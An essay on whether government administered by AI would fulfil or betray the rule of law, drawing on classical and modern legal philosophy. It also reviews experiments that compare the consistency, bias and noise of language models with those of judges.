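# Would government administered by AI fulfil or betray the rule of law?

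## What is the rule of law, and what would AI-administered government be?

The rule of law is the ideal that officials exercise public power under general, known rules that bind them as well as citizens. Its usual opposite is arbitrary government, in which a person's treatment depends on the mood, interest or prejudice of whoever is in charge. It also differs from rule by law, in which a ruler uses statutes and courts against others without being bound by them.

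AI-administered government is a newer and looser idea than the rule of law. It covers any arrangement in which software does work that officials used to do in applying public rules to people. It ranges from a program that calculates a pension to a still hypothetical state in which AI systems hear claims, issue permits, assess taxes and draft the regulations. Some supporters see it as the completion of the rule of law. They reason that if the trouble with government is that people run it, a government run by machines might at last be a government of laws. Whether that follows depends on what the rule of law requires, which philosophers and lawyers have long disputed.

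### "A government of laws, and not of men"

Aristotle, in *Politics*, asks whether it is better to live under the best man or the best laws. The case for laws is that they have no passions. Law is "reason unaffected by desire", while anyone who lets a man rule "adds an element of the beast", because passion distorts the judgment of even good rulers. The case for the best man appeals to medicine, where nobody gets well by being treated from a book. The reply is that a physician has no motive to depart from good practice, whereas magistrates do many things from spite and partiality, and a patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the physician would prefer the book. Much of the modern case for automation is already in this reply, which accepts that the book may be worse than an honest expert but holds that it is safer than a corrupt one.

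Aristotle thought that laws could not settle everything, because they are general and some matters of detail cannot be legislated. Officers trained by the law decide those matters as best they can. Government therefore still needs people as "guardians and ministers of the law", and he reports the view that there should be many of them rather than one.

The slogan came later. James Harrington's *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), a work of English republican theory, defined good government as "the empire of laws, and not of men" and credited the idea to Aristotle and the Roman historian Livy. John Adams cited all three writers for the definition of a republic in *Government of Laws, Not Men*, an excerpt from the letters he wrote against British policy on the eve of the American Revolution. He was later the main author of the Massachusetts Constitution of 1780 (text in the Commonwealth Museum's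 *John Adams & The Constitution of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 1780*). Article XXX bars the legislature, the executive and the courts from exercising one another's powers, "to the end it may be a government of laws, and not of men."

So the famous words state the purpose of separating powers. The articles around them make officers accountable to the people at all times, condemn punishment for acts that no earlier law had made criminal, and give an accused person the right to be fully heard. They promise judges as impartial "as the lot of humanity will admit". The drafters assumed that officials would be human, and their remedy for a biased official was another official, an election or a hearing. Anyone who uses the phrase to argue for government by machines shares the drafters' aim but proposes a different method.

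Thomas Hobbes had already called this idea a mistake in chapter 46 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he lists among Aristotle's errors the doctrine that laws and not men should govern. Hobbes argued that people obey those who they believe can kill or hurt them, and that a law can hurt nobody because it is "words and paper, without hands and swords of men". He also worried that subjects who believed the doctrine would call any governor they disliked a tyrant and feel entitled to rebel.

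Harrington quoted this passage and mocked it. He granted that a magistrate is to the law what a gunner is to his cannon. But he replied that one might as well argue that an army facing a battery is afraid of one man, because a cannon is only cold iron until someone fires it. His point was that the law matters as well as the magistrate. Luban (2000) puts a milder version of Hobbes's point in modern terms in *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*. He argues that laws do not rule, and that the rule of law is a particular, elaborate way for people to rule, which depends on how well they do it.

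When software applies a benefit rule and stops a payment, no clerk makes the decision, but people wrote and bought the software, and people can change it or switch it off. Although the law can seem to enforce itself, Hobbes's objection that laws need people to enforce them now applies to those people, and automation does not obviously remove it.

### King Rex and the eight criteria

"Laws should rule" is too vague to test anything against. The most widely used precise version comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who told a story about a bad king in *The Morality of Law* (1964).

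King Rex takes the throne wanting to be a great lawgiver. He repeals all existing law and tries to write a code, but finds that he cannot generalise, so he decides disputes one by one. After hundreds of rulings, neither he nor his subjects can detect a pattern. He takes lessons and writes a code, but keeps it secret. When his subjects object, he offers to decide each year's disputes at the start of the next, with the benefit of hindsight, and they explain that they need to know the rules beforehand. He then publishes a code that nobody can understand. His experts clarify the wording, which reveals that the provisions contradict each other. Annoyed, Rex has the contradictions removed and every requirement made stricter, so that a citizen who used to have ten days to answer a royal summons now has ten seconds. The next version requires only what people can do, but it is amended daily and nobody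 can keep up. When the text finally stabilises, Rex goes back to judging cases himself, and his judgments bear no visible relation to the code.

Each failure yields a criterion:

1. Generality. Officials decide by rules that cover whole classes of cases. A town that sets one fee for market stalls meets this; a mayor who names a price to each trader does not.
2. Publicity. People can find out what the rules are. A tax office that assesses them by an unpublished manual fails.
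3. Prospectivity. The rule comes before the conduct. A council may not ban parking on a street in June and fine the people who parked there in May.
4. Clarity. A reader, or at least a competent adviser, can tell what the rule requires. "Shopkeepers shall behave suitably" tells them next to nothing.
5. Consistency. The rules do not make incompatible demands, as they would if one regulation told a landlord to lock the fire door and another told him to leave it unlocked.
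6. Possibility of compliance. People are able to do what the rule asks. An office that requires homeless applicants to prove a fixed address has asked for something they cannot supply.
7. Stability. Rules last long enough for people to plan by them. A farmer who plants once a year cannot use a subsidy whose conditions change every month.
8. Congruence. Officials act as the declared rules say. If the statute allows thirty days for an appeal and the office closes files after twenty, the published rule is no longer the one in force.

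A government can meet most of these requirements partly, and every real government falls short on at least one. Fuller held that complete failure on any one of them results in no law at all, rather than bad law.

Congruence matters most for machine administration because it concerns how officials apply existing rules. Fuller thought it the most complex of the eight principles, and Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, reproduces his list of what can destroy it: mistaken interpretation, inaccessible law, lack of insight into what keeps a legal system sound, bribery, prejudice, indifference, stupidity and the drive toward personal power. Bribery and the drive toward personal power are human vices that someone might hope to remove by using machines, but nothing about a machine rules out mistaken interpretation or lack of insight.

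### Why Fuller thought the criteria were moral

Fuller thought the eight were more than good drafting advice, because to govern people by rules at all is to treat each of them as "a responsible agent", someone who can understand a rule, follow it and answer for breaking it. A ruler who makes a rule that is secret or impossible to follow shows indifference to that capacity. If officials stop believing in the capacity altogether, he wrote, "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him."

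*Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"*, a page of extracts from the book, includes an example from property law in which a river shifts course, taking twenty acres from one owner and adding twenty-five to another's land. The usual questions of fault and intent have no answer, and the court hardly knows what justice would be. Fuller thought that if law no longer rested on a view of people as responsible, every case would be like this one. He makes a similar point at the end of the Rex story, where the king's successor, Rex II, takes government away from the lawyers and gives it to psychiatrists and public relations experts so that people can be happy without rules.

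H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher who was Fuller's chief opponent, replied that Fuller's eight principles are matters of efficiency (Harmon, 2025, *Declaring Law*). Poisoning also has rules of good technique, he argued, but nobody would call them the inner morality of poisoning. Most philosophers at the time sided with Hart.

If Hart is right, the criteria describe a tool in working order, and a machine that scores well on them has done all that they require. On Fuller's view, the score is partly evidence of a relation of respect between those who govern and those they govern. Luban reads Fuller's whole book this way, as an account of the professional ethics of people who make and apply law. It is then unclear whether a system with no professional ethics, and perhaps no attitude towards anybody, can have that relation with the people it governs, or whether the people behind the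 system can have it through the system.

### Thin and thick conceptions

Fuller's list is a thin conception of the rule of law because it covers only form and procedure. Thick conceptions add substantive requirements, such as democracy, equality or human rights.

Joseph Raz defended a thin view in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977). For Raz, the rule of law is one of several virtues a legal system can have, just as sharpness is a virtue in a knife whatever it is used to cut. A regime that practises racial segregation could in principle satisfy it better than a decent democracy does. Raz rejected a thicker definition that would exclude such regimes because, if "the rule of law" means the rule of good law, explaining it requires a complete social philosophy and the term has no useful function of its own.

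Tom Bingham, a senior British judge, took a thicker view of the rule of law. Smuha (2024), in *The Rule of Law*, sets his eight ingredients beside Fuller's. Bingham's include accessible law, fair trials and adequate protection of human rights, and he denied that a state which persecutes part of its own people observes the rule of law merely because detailed and duly enacted statutes govern the persecution. He also asks that people be able to settle civil disputes without prohibitive cost or long delay, which automation is supposed to help with, so not everything on his list counts against machines.

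Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, fits neither camp neatly. He distrusts adding substantive ideals to the rule of law, because everyone then wants their own favourite included. But in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011) he argued that Fuller's list should, on any view, include a hearing before an impartial tribunal, where a person can answer the evidence and argue about what the law means. A government could meet all eight of Fuller's criteria without ever giving anyone such a hearing.

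The thin conception is nonetheless the fairest place to start. It gives machines what Tasioulas calls their "best shot", since consistency and treating like cases alike are the requirements they seem most likely to meet. Starting with a thick conception would settle some questions by definition. If the rule of law includes rule by elected people, for example, a machine government fails before anyone has looked at how it behaves. Most thick theorists also accept the thin requirements as part of their own, so a government that fails Fuller's criteria fails on nearly everyone's account, though one that meets them may still fail a thicker test.

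Smuha warns that authorities working from a list of criteria can pick the items that suit them and miss the purpose of the rule of law, which she takes to be limiting public power so as to protect people's liberty, dignity and agency. A ministry might, for example, advertise perfect consistency in applying rules that nobody can challenge. The criteria are a first test of machine government, but a system that passes them could still be an instrument of rule by law.

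### Three kinds of system, three degrees of handover

"AI" in government refers to very different kinds of system. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) found in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that much of the research fails to distinguish them, for example by opening with the dangers of one kind and then studying another. They identify five types, but three groups are enough for questions about legality.

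In a coded-rule system, people have written the rules as explicit instructions. The software that determines eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California works this way. Suppose a statute gives extra help to anyone who "lives alone". A programmer turns that into a test, perhaps whether only one person is registered at the address, and the software runs the test on every claim. An expert can read the rule and compare it with the statute, but a readable rule can still do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment and so may deny them to women on maternity leave.

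A statistical system scores or sorts cases using patterns learned from past data. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool trained on old child-welfare records rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect. For the claimant who says she lives alone, a statistical system would estimate how often claims like hers had proved false. Experts can inspect some of these models, including Allegheny's, but others are too complex to read. In either case, the output is a prediction based on a pattern that no legislature enacted. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher of technology, draws much the same distinction between code-driven and data-driven regulation in *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), and asks whether the techniques of legal prediction should count as law.

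A language model, which is trained on text, can read the statute, the claim form and the claimant's letter, then write a reasoned decision. It can handle a fact nobody planned for, such as a lodger who stays only three nights a week. This restores something like interpretation, which coded rules had removed. If the model is connected to an agency's databases, it can also look up records or send out the decision. A new difficulty is that the reasons a model writes may not reflect what produced its answer. It can also get the law wrong. New York City's chatbot for business owners told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

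The other distinction is how much the government hands over to software. The software may assist an official who still decides the case, decide the case itself, or make the rule. The table illustrates each combination.

| | Assists an official | Decides the case | Makes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded-rule system | Calculates an entitlement that a caseworker checks | Pays or refuses with no caseworker involved | The programmer's test for "lives alone" becomes the working definition |
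| Statistical system | Gives a screener a risk score | Stops payment when the score passes a threshold | Learned patterns settle who counts as high-risk |
| Language model | Summarises the file and drafts a letter | Writes and issues the decision | Drafts the regulation and revises it as cases come in |

The columns overlap. If an official has two minutes per file and always follows the software's score, the software in practice makes the decision, even if the official formally does. "Automated decision" here therefore means any official decision about a person that software makes or in practice settles. Writing the software can also involve making rules. The programmer who had to choose a test for "lives alone" made a small piece of law that no parliament voted on, perhaps without realising it.

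### The claim as an argument

With these pieces in place, the hope that machines will complete the rule of law can be written out:

1. Human officials are the source of arbitrariness in government.
2. Machines can remove human officials from the decisions.
3. Once the officials are gone, what remains to decide the case is the law.
4. Therefore, a government that machines administer is a government of laws and not of men.

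Politicians already reason roughly like this. When Albania's prime minister made an AI system minister for public procurement in 2025, he promised tenders free of corruption.

Much everyday experience supports Premise 1. Rule-sceptics dispute it, holding that legal rules do not settle, or do not really cause, the decisions made in their name. Hart's idea of open texture, that any general word leaves doubtful cases at its edges, poses a more moderate challenge. If the rules run out in such cases, officials are not the source of all the looseness in how rules are applied. Defenders of equity object that an official who departs from a rule because following it would defeat its purpose may be doing what justice requires, and that it is wrong to call this arbitrary.

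Hobbes's objection is to premise 2. The people who commission, write, train and control the software also hold public power. If they now make the choices that clerks used to make, human discretion has only moved from the clerks to them.

Most of the practical objections are to premise 3. The software that replaces the clerk may misstate the statute, predict an outcome when it should apply a rule, or reach the right result for non-legal reasons. It may also enforce a rule so completely that the rule no longer works as its makers intended. Someone who holds a thick conception can grant all three premises and still object to the conclusion, since a machine might apply wicked laws faithfully.

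The argument is also broader than its defenders need. They could say that officials cause much of the arbitrariness in government, and that giving machines some of the officials' part in decisions would bring the results closer to the declared law than they are now. Evidence that machines make mistakes would not refute this narrower claim, because officials make mistakes too. A critic would have to show that the machines' failures are more frequent than the officials', worse in kind, or harder to put right.

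## Would machines apply the law more consistently than officials do?

Human officials set a low standard of consistency. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared US asylum judges who sat in the same court and heard claims from the same country. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 5%. Both applied the same statute, and applicants could not choose their judge.

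Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein used the study as an example in *Noise* (2021), their book on unwanted variation in professional judgment. They divide noise into three kinds, which Tasioulas applies to courts. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who might decide the same file more harshly on the Monday after her football team loses. Level noise is variation between judges in average severity, and probably accounts for much of the Miami gap. Pattern noise is variation in which kinds of case each judge treats more harshly, and it is harder to spot. Two judges might each grant half of all claims, but one is generous to political dissidents and strict with people fleeing gangs, while the other does the opposite. Many of the results would be reversed if they exchanged files.

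All three kinds bear on congruence, Fuller's requirement that officials follow the declared rules. If the asylum statute gives one right answer to a claim and two judges give opposite answers, at least one has departed from the statute. If the statute leaves the answer open, neither judge has broken it, but the applicant's fate still depends on which judge hears the claim.

### Judging the result

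In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein argued that algorithms can remove noise and may also reduce bias, by which he means systematic error in one direction. A program given the same facts returns the same result whatever the time or place, and fatigue, bribes and fear of bad press do not affect that result.

The usual comparison between a machine and a careful judge also makes the present system look better than it is, because many people have no access to a judge at all. Tasioulas, who is unenthusiastic about AI judges, cites OECD research that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A machine that only matched the median official, but worked through the backlog, would give many people a decision they would otherwise wait years for.

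Critics reply that software does not reason as a lawyer does. Richard Susskind, a British writer on technology and the courts, calls this the "AI fallacy", the assumption that a machine can do a person's work only by copying how the person does it. He thinks the public should ask whether machines can, by whatever means, make decisions at least as good as human judges' decisions.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, turned the same attitude into a test in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He adapted Alan Turing's idea that a machine passes for intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In Volokh's version, a panel of expert lawyers reads judicial opinions. If the machine's opinions persuade them at least as well as those of human judges, he would in principle let the machine judge, even if nothing inside it resembles a legal rule. "Rule-following is as rule-following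 does", he writes. Many lawyers disagree, because they think the way a decision was reached can affect whether it is lawful.

Language models may already do well if the test is whether experts approve of their answers. Stanford University (2026) reports a blind trial, led by the law professor Julian Nyarko, in which 16 American law professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons between answers to students' questions about contract law. They rated the AI's answers significantly higher than those of fellow professors, and flagged them as misleading or harmful far less often. However, answering a student is easier than deciding a lawsuit, because nobody is arguing the other side.

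Volokh's panel could approve a very inconsistent judge because it reads one opinion at a time. If a system ruled for the landlord on one run and for the tenant on the next, with a fluent and well-cited opinion each time, the panel might find both persuasive, since close cases are by definition those in which a good lawyer can write either opinion. To detect the inconsistency, someone would have to submit the same case many times and compare the results.

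The boldest version of the case for machines assumes that no such difficulties exist. Kieffaber, in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new democratic republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model named Judge.AI applies them. A citizen can type in what she plans to do and learn whether it is legal and why. The answer is binding, so if she goes ahead and the state prosecutes her, the verdict will match it. The republic has no case law, judges or lawyers. Kieffaber stipulates that the machine is perfectly neutral and interprets words with perfect accuracy, and asks whether this country is a utopia or a dystopia.

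Kieffaber's target is textualism, the method of reading statutes by the ordinary meaning of their words, associated with the late US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia. Textualists defend it on several grounds, including democracy and legitimacy. Kieffaber argues that these all come down to predictability, and that Judge.AI would be more predictable than any court could be, so a textualist who calls it a dystopia was never really a textualist. He anticipates the objection that a tyrant can be predictable too. He replies that a despot who always rules in his own interest is easy to forecast in general, but his decisions can change on a whim, while written words do not. Others object that Judge.AI violates the separation of powers or the American ban on advisory opinions. He answers that such arrangements exist to contain human error and would be unnecessary without it.

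Judge.AI would give everyone a free and binding answer, in advance, about how the law applies to them, which no existing government does. Legal advice today is a guess about what an official will later decide, and rich people can afford better advice. Binding answers in advance would serve publicity, prospectivity and congruence.

But the story cannot show that real machines are consistent, because Kieffaber asks readers to assume it. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, because he and two co-authors have promoted a private AI arbitrator, Arbitrus. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, they say that it already performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000 (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025).

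### Consistent and wrong

Consistent decisions are not necessarily lawful. The simplest way to decide asylum cases without random variation would be to refuse everyone. This would be predictable and would treat like cases alike, but it would break the statute whenever an applicant was entitled to stay. A standard statistical result shows how consistency and legality trade off.

Take a benefit that the statute sets at $200 a week for a certain class of claimant. Call the difference between what a claimant receives and $200 the error. Bias is the average error. Noise is the spread of the errors around that average, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation. One common score for overall inaccuracy is the mean squared error, found by squaring each error and averaging the squares. The three quantities fit together neatly:

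mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This is because each error is the sum of the bias, *b*, and that decision's deviation from the average, *d*. The square of that sum is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The deviations average zero, so averaging over all the decisions removes the middle term and leaves the bias squared plus the average of *d*², which is the noise squared.

| Who decides | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
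|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who are right on average | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| A machine that always pays $194 | −6 | 0 | 36 |
| A machine that always pays $188 | −12 | 0 | 144 |

The machine that always pays $194 easily outperforms the officials, but the one that always pays $188 does worse than they do, even though it is just as consistent as the first. With officials this noisy, a noiseless machine does better as long as its bias stays below $10.

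This is a good argument for machines, and a better one than consistency alone, because it allows them to be imperfect. But the score leaves out the fact that the $194 machine never pays anyone what the statute says, which matters for the rule of law. If the officials' errors follow the usual bell curve, about 45% of their awards fall within $6 of the right sum, closer than the machine's. The machine has in effect replaced the legislature's figure with its own, which is a failure of congruence however well it scored on average.

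Bias and noise also differ in how people discover and repair them. Neighbours can discover noise by comparing their letters, but if a machine pays everyone $194 instead of $200, the letters agree and nobody suspects an error. Once someone does notice, a programmer can correct a single line of code and the agency can repay every claimant the same $6, whereas a memo won't make a thousand clerks consistent. A biased machine may therefore go wrong for longer but be easier to fix. Which of these matters more depends on whether anyone outside the agency checks the machine against the statute.

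### A war crimes appeal

Researchers can test whether actual language models are more biased or less noisy than judges by giving both the same cases. Holger Spamann and colleagues had American federal judges decide invented cases under controlled conditions. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, later gave the same case files to language models.

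The first file came from an experiment by Spamann and Kloehn (2016), *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, which adapted a real appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting atrocities because he had supplied the army that went on to commit them. On appeal, the dispute was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes.

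The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received an earlier appeal decision holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. The other half received one holding that it was required, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant Serb who had ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no obvious legal relevance to the appeal. The experimenters also surveyed law professors, who expected the precedent to have a stronger effect than the defendant's character.

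The 31 judges showed no significant response to precedent, but they upheld the unsympathetic man's conviction more often. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students from elite American law schools, who responded to precedent but not to how sympathetic the man was.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each of the four versions of the case to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, 25 times. The model behaved like the students. It differed most clearly from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the students did so about 91% of the time and the judges only about 40%. Its written reasons mentioned precedent 99% of the time, against 61% for the judges. No judge mentioned sympathy, although it evidently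 affected how they voted. Three of the judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they had entered, which the model never did.

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it decides by the stated rule alone. That is fair in comparison with the judges, but they estimate by regression that GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in roughly three-quarters of the runs in which the precedent favoured reversal. The precedent was persuasive and did not strictly bind the court, so upholding the conviction was not plain disobedience. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leaned toward upholding whatever the lower court had decided. In the terms of the benefit example, GPT-4o had less noise than the judges on this file and perhaps a bias of its own.

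There are other reasons for caution. The thirty-one judges were split among four versions of the case, about eight to each, and had less than an hour to decide. The trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for GPT-4o to process in full, so it worked from a summary it had written. War crimes appeals are also not typical of the cases courts hear.

### A car accident in Kansas

The second experiment addresses that last complaint by using a routine case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges which state's law governed the damages from a car accident. The court had valued the passenger's pain, scarring and other such losses at $750,000. Kansas capped damages of this kind at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so the choice of law changed the award by $500,000.

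In the hypothetical case, half of the judges sat in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The other half sat in South Dakota, where the court applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Lawyers call a test like this a standard, because it leaves the decision-maker to weigh several factors. The experimenters took this standard to point to the state where the driver and passenger had both lived. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people had lived in the other state. The experimenters also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, so the same person might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another. These three variations produced eight versions of the case, and each judge had 50 minutes to work on one.

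In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same papers that the judges had received, word for word, and ran each version 25 times. In all 200 runs, the model reached the answer that the experimenters had marked as legally correct. The judges had done so 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy for either party did not significantly affect the decisions of the judges or the model.

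A model that had read the original study in training might simply have remembered the answers, so Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 where the materials came from. It could not say, and on several occasions confidently credited them to Cass Sunstein. They also ran the case on seven other models:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
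| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The newest and strongest models in the comparison, which date from 2025, made no errors. The trend gives no reason to expect their successors to do worse on a similar problem.

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule. Posner and Saran suspect that it favoured the law of the parties' shared home regardless of the governing doctrine. This is a milder version of the asylum system that refuses everybody. GPT-4.1 would have received full marks on a test of consistency, even though it would have applied the wrong law to every litigant in Wyoming.

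### What counted as an error

The machine's advantage, 100% against 52%, depends heavily on what the experimenters counted as an error, as Posner and Saran acknowledge. They adopted the original definition, in which an error is any departure from the answer that the design fixed in advance. That definition is easy to defend for Wyoming, where the rule names the place of the accident and leaves little to argue about, but not for South Dakota.

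Under the standard there, a court considers the place of injury, the place of the conduct, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. An official comment says that a shared home state is "likely" to be the right choice, and courts in two South Dakota cases had chosen it. Posner and Saran read these materials as permitting exceptions. They quote a judge who chose Kansas because the car was rented there, the crash and all the medical treatment happened there, and the parties' common home in Nebraska seemed incidental. Many lawyers would respect those reasons, but the opinion counted as an error in the experiment.

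The comparison is fairer when the two states are separated. In Posner and Saran's figures, the judges gave the prescribed answer an average of about 77% of the time across the four Wyoming versions, where the rule was clear, and about 45% of the time for South Dakota. The Wyoming result is much better than a coin toss, but poor for experienced lawyers with the authorities in front of them. The judges also worked under worse conditions than in a real court, where they would have clerks, colleagues and more than 50 minutes.

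The judges also tended to err against applying the Kansas cap. If they had all followed the law as the experimenters defined it, 46% would have applied the cap, but only 31% did. In South Dakota, when the law pointed to the cap and the injured passenger was the sympathetic party, 18% applied it. Posner and Saran think some judges were confused about who had lived where, and others were unwilling to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Judges could avoid the cap more easily when the law was vaguer.

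Defenders of machine administration can fairly say that this is what they have been complaining about. The Kansas legislature had capped damages at $250,000, and unelected judges who disliked the cap found ways around it. But the cap's history complicates the complaint, because some of the judges' "errors" ran in the direction the law soon took. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as a violation of the right to a jury trial. Courts in more than a dozen states have rejected similar limits.

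For such reasons, Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. Legal realists hold that judges decide partly on moral and practical grounds, whatever their opinions say, and have long argued that such departures from formal rules help the law to develop and keep it acceptable to the public. If they are right, a perfectly formalist machine could endanger the rule of law. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner pressed this point, saying that the model decides like a law student and asking his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. He also spoke of a "paradox of the official story", since models learn law from opinions that may conceal how judges decide.

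The comparison with law students is a stronger objection to an AI supreme court than to an AI benefits office, because a clerk who calculates pensions is not expected to develop the law. When the rule is clear and the facts are agreed, congruence mostly requires formalism, and GPT-5 did better than the judges on that kind of work. The experiments are weaker evidence about contested standards, where the answer scored as correct may not have been the only lawful one.

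GPT-5 made no errors in 200 runs, but by a common rule of thumb, that record is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5% if the runs were independent. At that rate, an agency making a million such decisions a year could get as many as 15,000 wrong. The runs also covered only eight versions of one file, so we can't infer from them how the model would do on a different legal problem. Posner and Saran accept that repeated runs are more like asking one person the same question many times than like polling 200 judges.

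### The same case twice

Sunstein's claim that algorithms have no noise is most nearly true of systems that apply coded rules, because the same program with the same inputs gives the same output. But people may enter those inputs inconsistently. If one clerk records a part-time lodger as a member of the household and another does not, two claimants in identical circumstances will get different benefits, even if the code has no errors.

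Language models can be inconsistent too, because developers normally let them choose each word partly at random. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. On a clear question, one answer has nearly all the probability, so the randomness rarely affects the outcome. When the model is close to evenly split, it can decide the same file either way.

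Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested this in 2025 by asking GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of hypothetical disputes. Posner and Saran report that the models often contradicted themselves when asked the same question again, in up to half of the questions for some models, even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. This is likely because servers that handle many requests together do not always do their arithmetic in the same order, and tiny rounding differences can tip a close decision. This variation is occasion noise, and for the litigant who loses, it is no more defensible than a ruling influenced by the judge's football team.

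This is compatible with GPT-5's 200 identical results. GPT-5 produced them despite the ordinary amount of randomness, since OpenAI did not let users lower its temperature. The choice-of-law problem was probably clear enough for a strong model to settle, while the hypothetical disputes gave older models more trouble. Language models, like judges, may be consistent on easy cases and erratic on hard ones. The important difference would then be how many cases are easy for each, and that number has been rising for the models.

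Forcing a model to be consistent may make it less accurate. *Rating Roulette*, a 2025 study of language models that grade writing, found low agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. When the researchers switched off random sampling, so that the model always gave the same rating, its ratings agreed less well with those of human graders. The study did not involve legal questions, but its result fits the equation above, because a model's answers can end up further from the right one even when noise falls to zero.

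Sensitivity to wording is harder to fix than randomness. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' answers to legal questions depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt, and that different models substantially disagreed. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider asked models whether legal terms covered particular facts, and sometimes got wildly different answers when they changed the format of the question. The answers matched human judgments only weakly or moderately. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

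Posner and Saran found evidence for both sides. When they told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. An instruction about a legally irrelevant factor had weakened the model's response to a relevant one. GPT-5, by contrast, still followed the law every time when they reran the car accident scenario with a prompt that revealed the experiment and another that told the model to consider sympathy directly.

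Even if an agency gives the model the same instructions in every case, members of the public will word their applications differently. Two widows with the same income, each with a lodger, will describe their lives differently, and one of them may have a lawyer. If the wording affects the model's decision, the model will apply the law differently to the widow with better advice. Judge.AI would face the same problem. A citizen describes her plan in her own words, and a prosecutor later describes what she did in his. Unless the machine can identify the same act under different wording, the binding answer she received in advance protects her only if someone decides that the two descriptions match.

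Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that using a language model to interpret the law obscures value judgments behind what looks like a measurement, and that better models would not change this. They consider judges who ask a chatbot what a statutory word ordinarily means, as the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom did when deciding whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping". In a classic example, a sign bans vehicles from a park. To find out whether the ban covers a baby stroller, a judge could ask a model what share of the public would call a stroller a vehicle, or measure how close the two words are in the model's numerical representation of language. Researchers have shown that the results of both methods correlate with a survey of 2,800 English speakers, and Pruss and Allen accept for the sake of argument that the match will become very good. But they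 argue that somebody must still choose the method, the question and the words that matter, and that whether the ban covers strollers depends partly on what it is for.

They are right that such choices do not go away, but who makes them, and how often, affects consistency. A judge who can try six prompts until one suits her has more freedom than she had with a dictionary. If an agency chooses one prompt for everybody, its officials lose that freedom, which removes the noise between them. The agency's choice then biases every case it decides, for better or worse.

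The choice of model can matter even more. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. All of them had correctly calculated when a breach would pay. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal AI, suggests that they had absorbed different norms. Giving advice is different from making a ruling, and contract lawyers have argued for a century about whether breaking a contract is wrong. Still, the range is wider than that between the two Miami judges.

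The models in the same experiment showed the machine equivalent of pattern noise. When the researchers told each model to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it 21 points less often, and GPT-5's rate did not change. A government that knew each model's average severity would still not know how that model would respond to a new instruction.

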